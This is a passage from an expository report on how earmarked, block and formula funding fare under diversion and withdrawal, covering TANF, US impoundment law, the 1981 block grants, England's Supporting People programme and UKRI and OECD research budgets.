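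A cap on transfers does little when the original budget line is broad. A state that has reached its transfer limit can still spend TANF money directly on child care, because child care is within TANF's purposes. Ohio officials told GAO they preferred to keep the money in TANF, since a transfer would have committed it to child care alone.

### TANF's state spending requirement

TANF replaced programmes in which the federal government reimbursed part of whatever a state spent on poor families, so a state that cut its own spending also lost federal money. When Congress switched to a fixed grant in 1996, it needed another way to keep states spending, so it adopted a maintenance-of-effort rule. Each state must spend at least 80% of what it spent on the old programmes in fiscal year 1994, or 75% if enough of the families it helps are working or preparing for work. The state loses a dollar of its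 grant for every dollar it falls short, so it saves nothing by spending less than the minimum.

The floor came to about $10.5 billion across all states in fiscal year 2024. Congress never adjusted it for inflation. The Congressional Research Service calculates that inflation has halved the purchasing power of the federal grant since 1995, and inflation must have eroded the floor by about as much. In real terms, a state at the 75% level therefore has to spend little more than a third of what it spent in 1994. This is the same decay as in the numerical example, but rising prices cause it here instead of a growing budget.

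States report about $15 billion a year, well above the floor. This could mean that they would support these families even without the rule, but the figure also depends on what they may count, which is any state spending that serves one of TANF's four broad purposes. These include job preparation and the formation of two-parent families. GAO describes how Illinois and Massachusetts look through existing programmes for ones that fit these purposes, then count them towards the federal grant or the state requirement.

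Congress anticipated some of this. For an activity that the pre-1996 programmes did not cover, such as pre-kindergarten, a state may count only its spending above the 1995 level. A state that spent $20 million on pre-kindergarten in 1995 and spends $50 million today can count $30 million. But the 1995 level is also not adjusted for inflation, and rising prices alone would have taken the $20 million to about $40 million. About $20 million of the $30 million that the state counts therefore only covers the increased cost of the old programme.

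States may also count money spent by others. The Congressional Research Service traces this to a general rule that lets federal grant recipients meet cost-sharing requirements with the value of services donated by others. New Mexico asks charities across the state what they spend on eligible programmes and how many hours their volunteers work. In fiscal year 2023, third-party contributions met 15% of its requirement. Ohio met 8.8% of its own requirement with spending by a food bank association, after estimating what share of the food banks' clients qualified for TANF.

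GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012) found that the number of states using the practice rose from three in fiscal year 2007 to 13 in 2011. More states used it in 2009 and 2010, when an emergency fund offered extra federal money to states that increased certain spending. GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016) found that the number was 16 by 2015.

In the example, suppose a charity already spends 4 on the same families. The state counts that 4, cuts its own contribution from 10 to 6, and still reports that it met the floor of 10. Families lose 4, even though no money has moved from the charity to the state. By counting the charity's spending as its own, the state can use the grant to replace money it used to contribute. GBPI's *Georgia's Abuse of TANF Provision Gets Congressional Attention*, from a state policy institute, accuses Georgia of doing this by counting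 existing private services while eliminating state-funded ones such as subsidised employment. Not every state that counts charities has cut its own programmes, and Ohio officials told GAO that they weren't worried about meeting the floor without the food banks.

In October 2023 the Administration for Children and Families (2023), the federal agency that runs TANF, proposed to stop counting cash and in-kind contributions from non-governmental third parties. The Congressional Research Service still described these contributions as countable in May 2026.

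### Whether the rules are worth their cost

Complying with earmarking rules takes money and staff time that could have gone to the priority. US states spent about $3.3 billion on programme management in fiscal year 2022, or 10.4% of all Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) money. That figure includes much of the ordinary work of running welfare programmes, so it is a poor measure of what the rules themselves cost. The amount the rules keep from being diverted is even harder to measure, because it depends on what recipients would have done without them.

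In the numerical example, suppose that proving maintenance of effort costs 0.8, a tenth of the earmark. When the recipient's budget is 100, the rule raises spending on the priority by 7.2 more than an earmark alone would, nine times its cost. The gain falls to 2.2 at a budget of 150 and to 0.8 at 164. At larger budgets, the rule costs more than it adds to that spending, even where it still binds.

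Much of an audit's cost also doesn't depend on the size of the grant. A $20,000 audit takes 20% of a $100,000 grant but 0.2% of a $10 million one. The 2015 change to Title I was partly a trade-off between cost and accuracy, because the new test relies on cheaper evidence but misses some substitution.

A funder that can do little checking can rely on simply tracing its grant if the recipient spends nothing on the priority and has no plans to. Tracing is nearly worthless when the recipient already spends much more than the grant on the priority, unless a rule also covers the recipient's own money.

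### Lincoln v. Vigil and the wording of an earmark

None of these rules stops the funder from withdrawing the money. How easily a government can do so depends largely on where the legislature wrote the earmark.

The leading US case is Lincoln v. Vigil, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to American Indian and Alaska Native people, receives lump sums from Congress each year. In 1978 it put about $292,000 into a pilot project for disabled children in the Southwest. The project became the Indian Children's Program, whose staff visited communities in the region every month. Congress never expressly appropriated money for the program, but the Service reported on it repeatedly at budget hearings, and a House committee wrote that it was pleased with the program's success.

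In August 1985, when the programme was serving 426 children, the Service ended the programme's clinical work and reassigned the staff as consultants to programmes across the country. Children who had been eligible for treatment sued. Two lower courts held that judges could review the decision, and the appeals court relied partly on references to the programme in the legislative history of the appropriations acts.

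The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that Congress gives an agency a lump sum so that the agency can adapt to changing circumstances, which involves weighing programmes against each other. Courts therefore cannot ordinarily review how an agency divides the money, as long as the agency spends it on the purposes set by statute. The Service also did not have to invite public comment before ending the programme. The Court left open the children's constitutional claims, which the lower courts had not decided.

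Reports and hearings did not bind the Service because they were not law. An appropriations act passes both houses of Congress and goes to the president for signature, while a committee report explains what the committee expects. The Court noted that the acts themselves contained other restrictions on the Service's lump sum, including one on leases of permanent buildings. The Supreme Court later held again, in Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt, that restrictive language in committee reports is not legally binding.

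Suppose an act gives an agency $10 million for AI research, and the committee report says that $2 million of it should go to safety. The agency can spend nothing on safety without breaking the law. If the act itself says "of which not less than $2 million shall be for safety research", the agency must spend at least that much. An agency that ignores a committee report risks losing the committee's goodwill and some of next year's budget. That risk may be enough to protect a programme that committee members support, but the programme's beneficiaries cannot enforce the report's instruction.

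### Withheld and cancelled appropriations

Even when an earmark is in the statute, someone in the executive branch has to pay out the money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the act allows two kinds of withholding, and the president must notify Congress of either. A deferral is a temporary delay, which the president may use for contingencies or savings but not because he opposes the programme. A rescission is a proposal to cancel the money permanently, for any reason including policy. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, he must release the money.

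GAO issued a series of decisions under this act in 2025. Its list of ten recent decisions records four violations, two mixed results and four cases with no violation. One of the violations concerned research grants from the National Institutes of Health. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) concluded that the agency had unlawfully withheld grant money. The agency did not answer GAO's questions, so GAO relied on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) found that the department had unlawfully delayed money for a schools programme for policy reasons.

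A GAO decision does not itself release money. If an agency still refuses to pay, the head of GAO may sue. MeriTalk reported that Gene Dodaro, who held that post, told a House hearing he needed to be careful about going to court because he wanted to win when he did.

A president can exploit a weakness in the 45-day rule by withholding money near the end of the fiscal year. Most annual appropriations expire on 30 September. If Congress does not act on a rescission proposed in June, the president has to release the money, but if he proposes it in late September, the money expires first. This is called a pocket rescission, and GAO considers it illegal. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) also opposes it but points out that the 1974 act does not directly address it, so administrations have faced no consequences.

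President Trump used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. In a brief unsigned order, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion of it without deciding whether pocket rescissions are lawful. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that the Court thought the administration had a strong argument that outside groups may lack standing to sue under the impoundment law. The Court also gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

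On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until November, Trump cancelled about $810 million more, this time mostly for domestic programmes. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled by President Trump* (2026) reports that $567 million of it was for services for refugees and other non-citizens, and tens of millions were for research and non-profit grants related to climate change or to racial and gender minorities. Within days, GAO repeated that the president could not withhold money past its expiry date.

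Six states and several organisations sued, some of them in the last hours of the fiscal year. On 30 September, Judge Jia Cobb temporarily delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support while the case continued. The foreign affairs argument should carry less weight in these cases, but it is still unclear who may sue. Recipients' one remedy outside the impoundment law is to argue that the president has violated the Constitution or the appropriations acts themselves. The states make both arguments.

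Congress could close the gap by setting a deadline for releasing money. Representative Brendan Boyle has sponsored a bill that would require the White House budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires. Republican leaders rejected a similar idea, a ban on rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*. A president with enough votes in Congress can still get funding rescinded through the ordinary process, as happened in 2025 when Congress approved about $9 billion of rescissions requested in June.

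Federal regulations also allow agencies to terminate a grant they have already awarded if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", so a recipient can lose the money without doing anything wrong. In July 2026, a judge stopped the budget office from applying such a rule to states' existing grants (Rowe, 2026, *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*). A recipient negotiating an earmark should therefore read the termination clause as closely as the stated purpose.

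A legislature can avoid the yearly deadline by giving a programme a permanent source of money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, instead of from annual appropriations. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and its acting director, Russell Vought, refused. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon ruled the refusal unlawful in September 2026 and was the third court to reject the administration's reading of the funding law.

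## Block and general grants: what flexibility buys and what happens to the targeted programme

Earmarks cost money to enforce and limit the recipient's use of its own judgement. A funder can avoid both problems by giving general money, or a block grant for a broad area, and letting the recipient choose what to fund. The effect on the original priority depends on how much the recipient cares about it and whether the funder keeps the grant at its old size.

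### The case for general money

Supporters of general funding argue that recipients know local needs better than a distant funder does. The Congressional Research Service reports that advocates of block grants also think voters can hold state and local officials to account more easily than they can federal administrators, because those officials are closer and more visible. The Partnership for Health Act of 1966 merged nine health grants into the first modern US block grant. *Federal Approaches to Funding Public Health Programs*, a literature review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes a survey in which all but one state praised the grant's flexibility. Kentucky's officials welcomed the chance to focus on actual problems instead of low-priority areas.

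Local knowledge helps a funder only if the recipient wants roughly what the funder wants. A state may know how many of its children have lead poisoning and still prefer to spend its health grant on something else.

Needs also change faster than laws. Suppose a health department receives $1 million that it may spend only on tuberculosis. If tuberculosis cases halve and measles breaks out, the department has to keep spending the money on tuberculosis until the legislature rewrites the grant. With general funding, it could move the money to measles within weeks. This flexibility matters most in fields where nobody can predict next year's problems.

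Running many small grants also creates a lot of administrative work. In its 1995 review of block grants, GAO counted 163 federal programmes for employment training, spread over 15 departments, and more than 90 for early childhood. Before one set of health grants merged, Texas had to submit 90 copies of five separate applications. Block grants reduced this work. In GAO's surveys of 13 states, almost two-thirds of respondents said they spent less time on applications, and almost three-quarters said they spent less time reporting to the federal government.

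It is much less clear that the states saved money. Some supporters had predicted that administrative savings alone would offset 20 to 25% of the funding cuts that came with the 1981 block grants, but the HHS Office of Inspector General notes that they later admitted the savings were smaller. Most evaluations found no conclusive evidence that administrative costs fell by even 10%. Some of the paperwork may have moved from the states to the local organisations they fund.

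The last argument for general money is that earmarks make budgets rigid. According to a column in the Indianapolis Business Journal, tying taxes to programmes can leave important services short of money while less important ones have plenty, depending on how much each tax raises. If a state pays for clinics from a tobacco tax and smoking falls by a third, the clinics lose a third of their money even if they have as many patients as before. Earmarks also concentrate cuts on unprotected spending when total revenue falls. If a government has committed 80% of its budget to fixed purposes and revenue falls by 10%, it must cut everything else by half.

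### The case for earmarks

A narrow purpose makes it easier to check what the money bought. Block grants usually come with lighter reporting rules, and states often report in different formats, so a funder can't easily compare states. In 1991, GAO examined a drug treatment block grant that reserved money for women's services. It found that Congress could not tell whether the reserved money had helped pregnant women and mothers of young children, because the health department had never specified what states should report.

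Earmarks also let members of Congress take credit for a named programme, and interest groups would rather lobby one Congress than 50 state legislatures. Both groups' enthusiasm for earmarks is therefore weak evidence that earmarks serve the public better.

Economists have a stronger argument for earmarked grants when a programme also benefits people outside the recipient's territory. Suppose a disease control programme costs a state $1 million and brings benefits worth $800,000 to its own residents and $600,000 to people in neighbouring states. The programme is worth having, but a state that considers only its own residents will not pay for it. A general grant doesn't change that calculation. If the federal government instead offers to pay 40% of the programme's cost, the state pays $600,000 for benefits worth $800,000 to its residents, so it has a reason to go ahead. Much research has the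 same problem, because people who did not pay for it can use the results.

Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, argued that separate earmarked taxes let voters judge each service on its own. When a general fund pays for several services, voters influence only the total, and a budget authority decides how to divide the money.

Suppose the median voter, whose middle position decides a majority vote, wants to pay $30 for police and $10 for parks, but the authority always splits its budget evenly between them. She would have to vote for a $60 budget to get the police force she wants, which would mean paying $30 for parks, while a $20 budget would fund the parks she wants but leave only $10 for police. She might compromise on $40 and get $20 of each. With two earmarked taxes, she can vote for $30 for police and $10 for parks, and get what she wants for the same $40.

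Buchanan's argument for earmarking requires voters to control each tax and the revenue from that tax to determine spending. If the government can offset a police tax by withdrawing other money from the police, the voters' separate choice has little effect. Separate choices can also hurt a valuable service that few voters understand, since a general fund might have paid for it alongside more popular ones. The argument therefore supports earmarking when the aim is to follow voters' wishes, but a funder that wants to protect a particular priority needs a different reason.

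### The 1981 block grants

In 1981, Congress merged more than 50 categorical programmes and three existing block grants into nine block grants for health, social services, education and community development. Most existing categorical programmes stayed as they were. GAO followed the change in 13 states, which had about 48% of the US population but were not a representative sample.

Congress cut funding when it replaced the old programmes with more flexible block grants. Funding fell 12%, from about $8.3 billion for the old programmes in 1981 to $7.3 billion for the new grants in 1982. Community services lost 30% and social services 20%, while the grant for development in small cities grew by 10%.

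The states offset much of this at first. In the three health block grants, at least 57% of the previous year's awards were still available to spend in 1982, but by 1983 this carried-over money made up only 7% of spending. States also moved $125 million between block grants in those two years. Ninety percent of it went from home energy assistance, whose federal funding had risen slightly, to social services, which had lost the most dollars.

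Many states also spent more of their own money when federal money fell, which is the opposite of substitution. In the health and social services grants, state spending rose between 1981 and 1983 in 85% of the cases GAO examined. Across all the grants it studied, total programme spending rose in three-quarters of cases, but in only a quarter after adjusting for inflation.

States chose which programmes to rescue, however. They mostly supported health and social services, which they had paid for and run for years, and did less for community services, where federal officials had previously dealt directly with local organisations. The primary care block grant fared worst. It required states to contribute a matching 20% in 1983 and 33% in 1984, which many would not or could not pay, and the programme ended in 1986.

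States had freedom within each grant, but the HHS Office of Inspector General concludes that they did not substantially change their priorities. They did tend to give more to services for disabled children and less to preventing lead paint poisoning. Under the social services grant, they favoured protective services for children and adults and often made it harder to qualify for day care. The programmes that did best financially tended to be statewide and to have a history of state funding, whereas officials saw the lead paint programme as a narrow urban concern with little state involvement.

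An earmark adds most when the recipient would spend nothing on the priority without it, but that recipient is also likely to abandon the priority if a block grant replaces the earmark. The change is much safer where recipients already support the programme, though the earmark was probably adding less there.

Opponents also feared that states would move money away from poor people. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of the Reagan-era grants that found no such shift. The Inspector General's review reached a more cautious conclusion, because few researchers had examined the effect on the poor and some programmes had tightened their income limits while funding fell.

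Between 1983 and 1991, Congress took back some of the states' freedom through set-asides and cost ceilings. Set-asides eventually covered 60% of the maternal and child health grant, with 30% for preventive and primary care for children and 30% for children with special health care needs. However, the restricted share fell in two grants, and five of the 11 grants that GAO reviewed allowed states to apply for exemptions.

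GAO attributes the new restrictions partly to missing information. The 1981 law had barred federal agencies from imposing burdensome reporting requirements, and when Congress worried that states were neglecting national needs, it had little comparable data to show whether they were. A recipient that wants to keep its flexibility therefore has reason to publish how it spends the money.

The grants' size was a longer-lasting problem. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that five block grants from the 1980s lost value after inflation between 1986 and 1995, while total federal grants grew by 66%. Inflation-adjusted funding per person for the Community Development Block Grant fell from about $48 in 1978 to $13 by 2006.

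Critics argue that broad grants lose funding because it is harder to win political support for them than for programmes with a specific purpose. But legislators who already want to spend less may choose block grants as a way to do it. The 1981 law merged the programmes and cut their funding at the same time, so its history cannot show that merging them caused the cuts.

### Cash assistance under TANF

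TANF, the block grant for low-income families, has run for much longer. Its fixed federal grant, now about $16.4 billion a year, is based on each state's peak federal funding between fiscal years 1992 and 1995.

Congress set these amounts until 2002 and has extended them since without adjusting for population or the number of poor families. The current extension runs until 31 December 2026. Inflation has cut the grant's value by about half. The formula also preserved old differences between states. The Congressional Research Service calculates that in fiscal year 2024 the grant provided $358 per poor child in Texas and $4,420 in Vermont.

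The share that reaches families as cash has fallen even more. The Administration for Children and Families' *FY 2024 TANF and Maintenance of Effort (MOE) Financial Data* shows that basic assistance, mostly regular cash payments, fell from 70.9% of combined federal and state funds in fiscal year 1997 to 21.8% in 2024. Of the $37.5 billion total in 2024, 17.0% went to child care, 10.8% to refundable tax credits, 9.2% to pre-kindergarten and Head Start, 8.1% to child welfare services and 7.7% to work, education and training.

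States have a reasonable defence for spending this money on services other than cash payments. The number of families receiving assistance fell from 5.1 million in March 1994 to fewer than 924,000 in December 2025, so cash payments need less money than they did. *PRWORA at 30* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's report on the 1996 law, also finds that employment among single mothers is close to a record high. A mother whose earnings disqualify her from cash payments may benefit more from child care or a tax credit. The law allows this spending, and available reports suggest that the services generally go to disadvantaged people.

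States helped to cause the decline in cash assistance caseloads that is supposed to justify the policy. The Service attributes the decline both to fewer families qualifying and to fewer of those who qualify receiving aid. States have an incentive to reduce their caseloads, because a reduction counts towards their work targets whether or not the families who leave have found jobs. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty organisation, adds that time limits and work reporting rules make the programme harder to use, and that benefits in many states have fallen behind inflation.

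The defence also accounts for only some of the money. Child care, tax credits and work programmes together made up 35.5% of spending in 2024. Even if they had received nothing in 1997, their growth would explain less than three-quarters of the 49-percentage-point fall in basic assistance's share. Some TANF money has probably gone to people who aren't poor, including through college scholarships for middle- and high-income people without children.

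States had also left about $9.7 billion of federal TANF money unspent by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *TANF and MOE Spending and Transfers by Activity, FY 2024* (2026). They may save it for a recession, when more families need help, but the reserve has reached nearly 60% of a year's federal funding.

The agency calls the overall pattern "mission creep" and complains mainly that states spend too little on work programmes, fatherhood and two-parent families. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that supports more direct cash aid, thinks the neglected purpose is helping families afford their basic needs. Each critic can point to one of TANF's four purposes. When a grant covers several purposes, people may disagree about whether a state has diverted the money.

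### A smaller total or a smaller share

Spending on a priority can fall because the whole grant shrinks or because the recipient gives the priority a smaller share of it. If the grant is shrinking, the funder has to restore the money, and reserving a share for the priority won't help. If the share is shrinking, a larger grant may only pay for more of everything else.

The two effects can be measured separately. Let T₀ and T₁ be the inflation-adjusted total at the start and end of a period, and s₀ and s₁ the priority's shares of it. The smaller total accounts for s₀(T₀ − T₁) of the fall in the priority's funding, and the smaller share accounts for T₁(s₀ − s₁).

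The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Investing TANF Dollars in Basic Assistance Is Vital for Families* puts TANF spending on basic assistance at $14 billion in 1997, or $26.3 billion in 2023 dollars. By 2023 it had fallen by $18 billion to $8.3 billion, about a quarter of all TANF funds. Combined with the official 1997 share of 70.9%, these figures imply that total funds fell from about $37 billion to $33 billion in 2023 dollars. Reallocation therefore explains most of the decline in basic assistance, as the first row of the table shows.

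| Total funds in 2023 | Fall caused by the smaller total | Fall caused by the smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion, as implied by states' reports | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| $18.5 billion, if the total had lost half its 1997 value | $13 billion | $5 billion |

The table includes a second row because the reported total may be misleading. States report far more than their required minimum, partly by counting charities' spending and existing programmes. Without that excess, the total would have lost about half its value to inflation, as the federal grant and the minimum have. If none of the excess were new money for poor families, that loss would explain most of the fall in cash aid. The true figure probably lies between the two rows, so TANF is an example of both reallocation and withdrawal by inflation.

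### Supporting People in England

The same distinction matters for Supporting People, an English programme that helped vulnerable people live independently, for instance through visits from a support worker. Councils ran it with ring-fenced money from 2003. The government raised the first year's budget from £1.4 billion to £1.8 billion, according to Community Care's *Anger over ‘cost-shunting’ claims as review scrutinises programme costs*. An official review then judged £1.8 billion too much for these services, and the government told councils to find efficiency savings of 2.5% in the following year.

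The government removed the ring-fence in April 2009. Ministers had consulted 15 councils, along with providers and users of the services, during 2008. The government told Parliament that nobody had raised serious concerns (Hansard, *Supporting People Programme*, 2009). That was weak reassurance, because the consultation took place before councils could redirect the money, and councils stood to gain from the extra freedom.

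Merrick (2009) reported a warning from the Audit Commission, which inspected local public services, that support might be at risk. Half of all service contracts were due to end within two years, so councils would soon have an opportunity to cut. A parliamentary committee nevertheless supported the change in November 2009. UK Parliament's *Report looks at local support for vulnerable groups* (2009) explains that the committee wanted to protect the services through openness and strong monitoring rather than by restoring the ring-fence. The government agreed that councils should have to justify any decision to spend the money elsewhere.

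However, Inside Housing's *The story behind a 15 per cent drop* found from freedom of information requests that the number of homes receiving support had already fallen by 15% while the ring-fence was still in place. The ring-fence had kept councils from moving the grant to other services, but it did not guarantee how much support the grant would buy. Comparisons of services before and after 2009 therefore have to allow for a decline that had already begun.

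National allocations are also a poor guide to spending from 2010, because the money then formed part of a wider grant to each council, and only a council's own accounts could show how much still went to housing support. Wales and Northern Ireland are useful comparisons because they still had the ring-fence in 2009, according to the Independent Living Fund (2009), a government fund for disabled people. If support fell much faster in England than in places that kept the ring-fence and faced similar budget pressure, that would be good evidence that removing it did harm.

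### When a formula protects a programme better than an annual earmark

A formula protects a programme better than an annual earmark when the main danger is that the funder will withdraw the money. The legislature has to set the amount of an earmark every year, which gives opponents a regular chance to remove it. A formula written into law gives legislators a default. TANF's funding also needs periodic renewal, but Congress has kept the basic grant at almost the same figure for three decades.

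That protection applies only if the formula sets the size of the grant. The Community Development Block Grant's formula takes account of poverty, overcrowding and the age of housing, but it only divides whatever Congress provides, so it did not stop funding per person from falling by almost three-quarters. The 1981 law required states to pass 90% of the community services grant to established local organisations and similar groups, but this did not prevent the 30% cut. The cash aid programme before TANF had much stronger protection, because federal payments rose automatically when states spent more.

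A formula with a fixed amount also loses value to inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant*, the basic TANF grant lost 49% of its value between 1997 and 2024, which works out to about 2.5% a year. Suppose an annual earmark starts at the same size and keeps up with inflation, but could be permanently cancelled in any year. On average, it will be worth more than the fixed grant if the chance of cancellation is below 2.5% a year, and less if it is higher. A priority with many political opponents is therefore safer with the fixed formula. If the formula rises with inflation, it is better than the earmark whenever the earmark is more likely to be cancelled than the formula is to be repealed.

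A formula that guarantees payments does not protect a programme if the recipient moves the money elsewhere. Under TANF, the US welfare block grant, the formula kept federal payments coming while the share spent on cash assistance fell by more than two-thirds. A funder that expects money to be diverted as well as withdrawn needs a formula grant with a narrow purpose, and has to accept that the recipient will respond more slowly when needs change.

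## Research budgets: institutional funding, directed programmes and fixed shares

Research funders choose between the same designs but find it harder to tell whether the money served its purpose. A city can count the patients its clinics treat, but if eight out of ten research projects produce nothing useful, the funder may not be able to tell whether the work was poor, the laboratory worked on something else, or the ideas were wrong in ways nobody could have known. OECD's *R&D tax incentives* cites this uncertainty among the reasons for governments to subsidise research.

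Research funding can also produce useful results outside the field the funder had in mind. According to the economist Kyle Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), about half the patents that came from extra money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, concerned diseases other than the intended one. A funder who judged the money only by its effect on the intended disease would count the patents on other diseases as a loss, even though nobody diverted the money.

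Researchers are also specialised, so they can't change fields as quickly as a government can move money. A chemist who has spent 15 years on batteries can't become a competent virologist in a year. An earmark for a new topic can therefore arrive before there are enough researchers to spend it well.

The people best able to judge a proposal usually work in the same field and compete for the same money. Funders rely on them to decide which projects are good and often which ones belong to the field. They lose that expertise when they overrule these reviewers, but if they always defer, the recipients define the priority. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing existing research money better would raise output as much as increasing budgets by about 40%. They also find that the gap between what researchers have and what they should have is hard to predict, so a central funder can't easily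 correct it.

### Dual support in the United Kingdom

British universities receive public research money through two channels, an arrangement called dual support. In England, a formula divides quality-related (QR) funding among universities according to the quality, volume and cost of their research. Expert panels grade that research once every several years. Universities also apply to research councils for competitive grants to fund particular projects.

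UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, includes the seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which pays out quality-related (QR) funding. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* calls QR funding "un-hypothecated block grants", meaning that the money is not earmarked. A university that earns it through its physics department may spend it on historians, or on a new line of work that no council would yet support.

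The two channels depend on each other. Research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost, so a university that wins a grant for a £1 million project has to find £200,000 elsewhere, and QR is an obvious source. The earmarked grant then draws in general money instead of freeing it, which is close to the opposite of substitution. A government that directs more grants towards its own priorities therefore also steers some of the QR money that universities are supposed to spend as they choose.

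UKRI plans to keep QR at about 64p for every £1 it invests through eligible competitive activities. If spending on those activities grows by £100 million, QR has to grow by £64 million to keep the ratio. The ratio therefore protects general funding as a set-aside protects a priority, and its effect also depends on what is counted. For 2025/26, DSIT, the government's science department, left overseas aid money out of the calculation but included dual support for new strategic programmes. A 2017 law requires ministers to consider the balance between QR and competitive funding but doesn't set a figure.

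### UKRI's allocation by purpose

Until recently, UKRI announced a budget for each council, and the council divided it between researchers' own proposals and programmes on chosen topics. In December 2025, UKRI announced that it would allocate money by purpose instead. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides £38.6 billion over four years among four "buckets". The percentages in the table are calculated from its figures.

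| Purpose | 2026/27 (£m) | 2029/30 (£m) | Change in cash | Share of budget, 2026/27 | Share of budget, 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13.1% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +18.7% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| Talent, infrastructure and other support | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11.1% | 21.7% | 22.3% |
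| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8.3% | 100% | 100% |

A diagram in UKRI (2026) shows curiosity-driven research receiving 50.6% of the same budget in 2026/27, but it leaves the fourth bucket out of the total. Both figures are correct, but a promise to spend "half" the budget on curiosity-driven research would be worth about £1 billion less if the fourth bucket were excluded.

The flat total is only a rough guide to whether the new model protects curiosity-driven research. If prices rise by 2% a year, the bucket will lose about 6% of its real value by 2029/30. Part of that fall is only relabelling, because UKRI will move some items to other buckets in 2027/28. Applicant-led grants, for which researchers propose their own topics, rise from £815 million to £866 million, enough to keep up with 2% inflation. UKRI also promises that the core of QR will keep up with expected inflation. Most of the fall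 is in other items, such as institutes and infrastructure, which drop from £580 million to £538 million. UKRI is also phasing out some smaller Research England funds, worth about 3% of QR, and moving the money into applicant-led grants, so universities will have to compete for it.

The directed money changes more. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that AI research gains the most, rising from £143 million in 2026/27 to £397 million in 2029/30. That £254 million increase is slightly larger than the growth of the whole bucket for government priorities. The rest of the bucket therefore gets about the same total cash, although individual lines change a lot. Life sciences, for example, falls from £286 million to £234 million.

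Over the same period, the applicant-led budget of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, where many computer scientists apply, rises only from £292 million to £295 million. A researcher with an unfashionable idea about AI will find little more money in open competition, though much more will be available for ideas that fit a government programme. UKRI's tables don't separate AI safety from other AI research.

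UKRI also wants its investments to attract an average of £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. Unlike a matching requirement, this is a target for the whole portfolio, and companies can help UKRI meet it with money they were going to spend anyway.

The change also makes diversion harder to detect. UKRI warns that the new allocations can't be directly compared with earlier budgets, including those of individual councils, and asks readers to treat the figures as a guide. CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for science funding, asked for more effort to make comparisons with past budgets possible. A later UKRI diagram shows how its 2025/26 budget lines feed into the new buckets, but "responsive research" in the old budget (£737 million) may not cover the same grants as "applicant-led research" in the new one. Without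 a consistent series of figures, nobody can tell whether a new programme adds to a field's funding or replaces what a council was already spending on it.

Discretion has moved upwards too. Previously, a council that saw a neglected problem could shift its own budget towards it. Now each programme has a single senior leader, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* reports that the department will be able to drop investments that aren't "delivering the outcomes expected". This may help when a programme is plainly failing, but research that takes years to produce results can look like a failure in the meantime.

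### How much government research money has a stated goal

Britain is tying more of its research money to specific policy goals, while rich countries as a group are tying slightly less. The OECD published the latest figures on 17 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OCDE* (2026). IT-Online reports that 66.4% of OECD governments' research budgets served a specific policy goal in 2025, down from 68.0% in 2024. In the European Union, the share fell from 45.4% to 44.2%. Eurostat figures in Eunews (2026) closely match the EU share, with 37.3% of EU research budgets in general university funding, 18.4% in other research for general knowledge, and the remaining 44.3% in everything else.

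The OECD calls this share "directional". To calculate it, statisticians sort each budget item into one of 14 objectives listed in the OECD's guidance, *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015). Twelve are goals such as health, energy, agriculture and defence. The other two cover the general advancement of knowledge, one funded through general university funds and the other through sources such as research councils that support many fields.

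International figures classify government research funding by the funder's main purpose, not by the content of the research. In the OECD's example, a defence ministry pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military sites, and the money counts as defence even though the scientists work on energy. An item with several purposes still gets only one label. The figures therefore show what governments intended when they set their budgets, and they would not change if a laboratory then did something else.

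Directed funding fell by a larger percentage than its share of research budgets, because total budgets also shrank by 2.7% after inflation. If the 2024 total was 100, directed funding fell from 68.0 to about 64.6, a drop of 5%. A little over half of that drop came from the smaller total and the rest from the smaller share. Undirected funding rose by about 2%.

The OECD's directed share can fall even if no government changes its priorities. Suppose two countries each spend 100 on research, with 90% of it directed in one and 45% in the other. Their combined directed share is 67.5%. If the first country cuts its budget by 8% across the board, the combined share falls to 66.6%, although neither country has changed its own share. The United States, which directs most of its research budget, cut it by 7.8% in 2025, so this effect probably explains some of the OECD's decline. The goals of directed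 funding can also change while its share stays the same. The OECD (2026) reported a growing emphasis on defence in 2024.

Counting tax incentives lowers the directed share further. Governments let companies deduct research costs from their taxes at favourable rates, and the companies choose the projects. Official research budgets exclude this relief. When the OECD added it for 2024, the directed share of public support fell from 68.0% to 55.6%.

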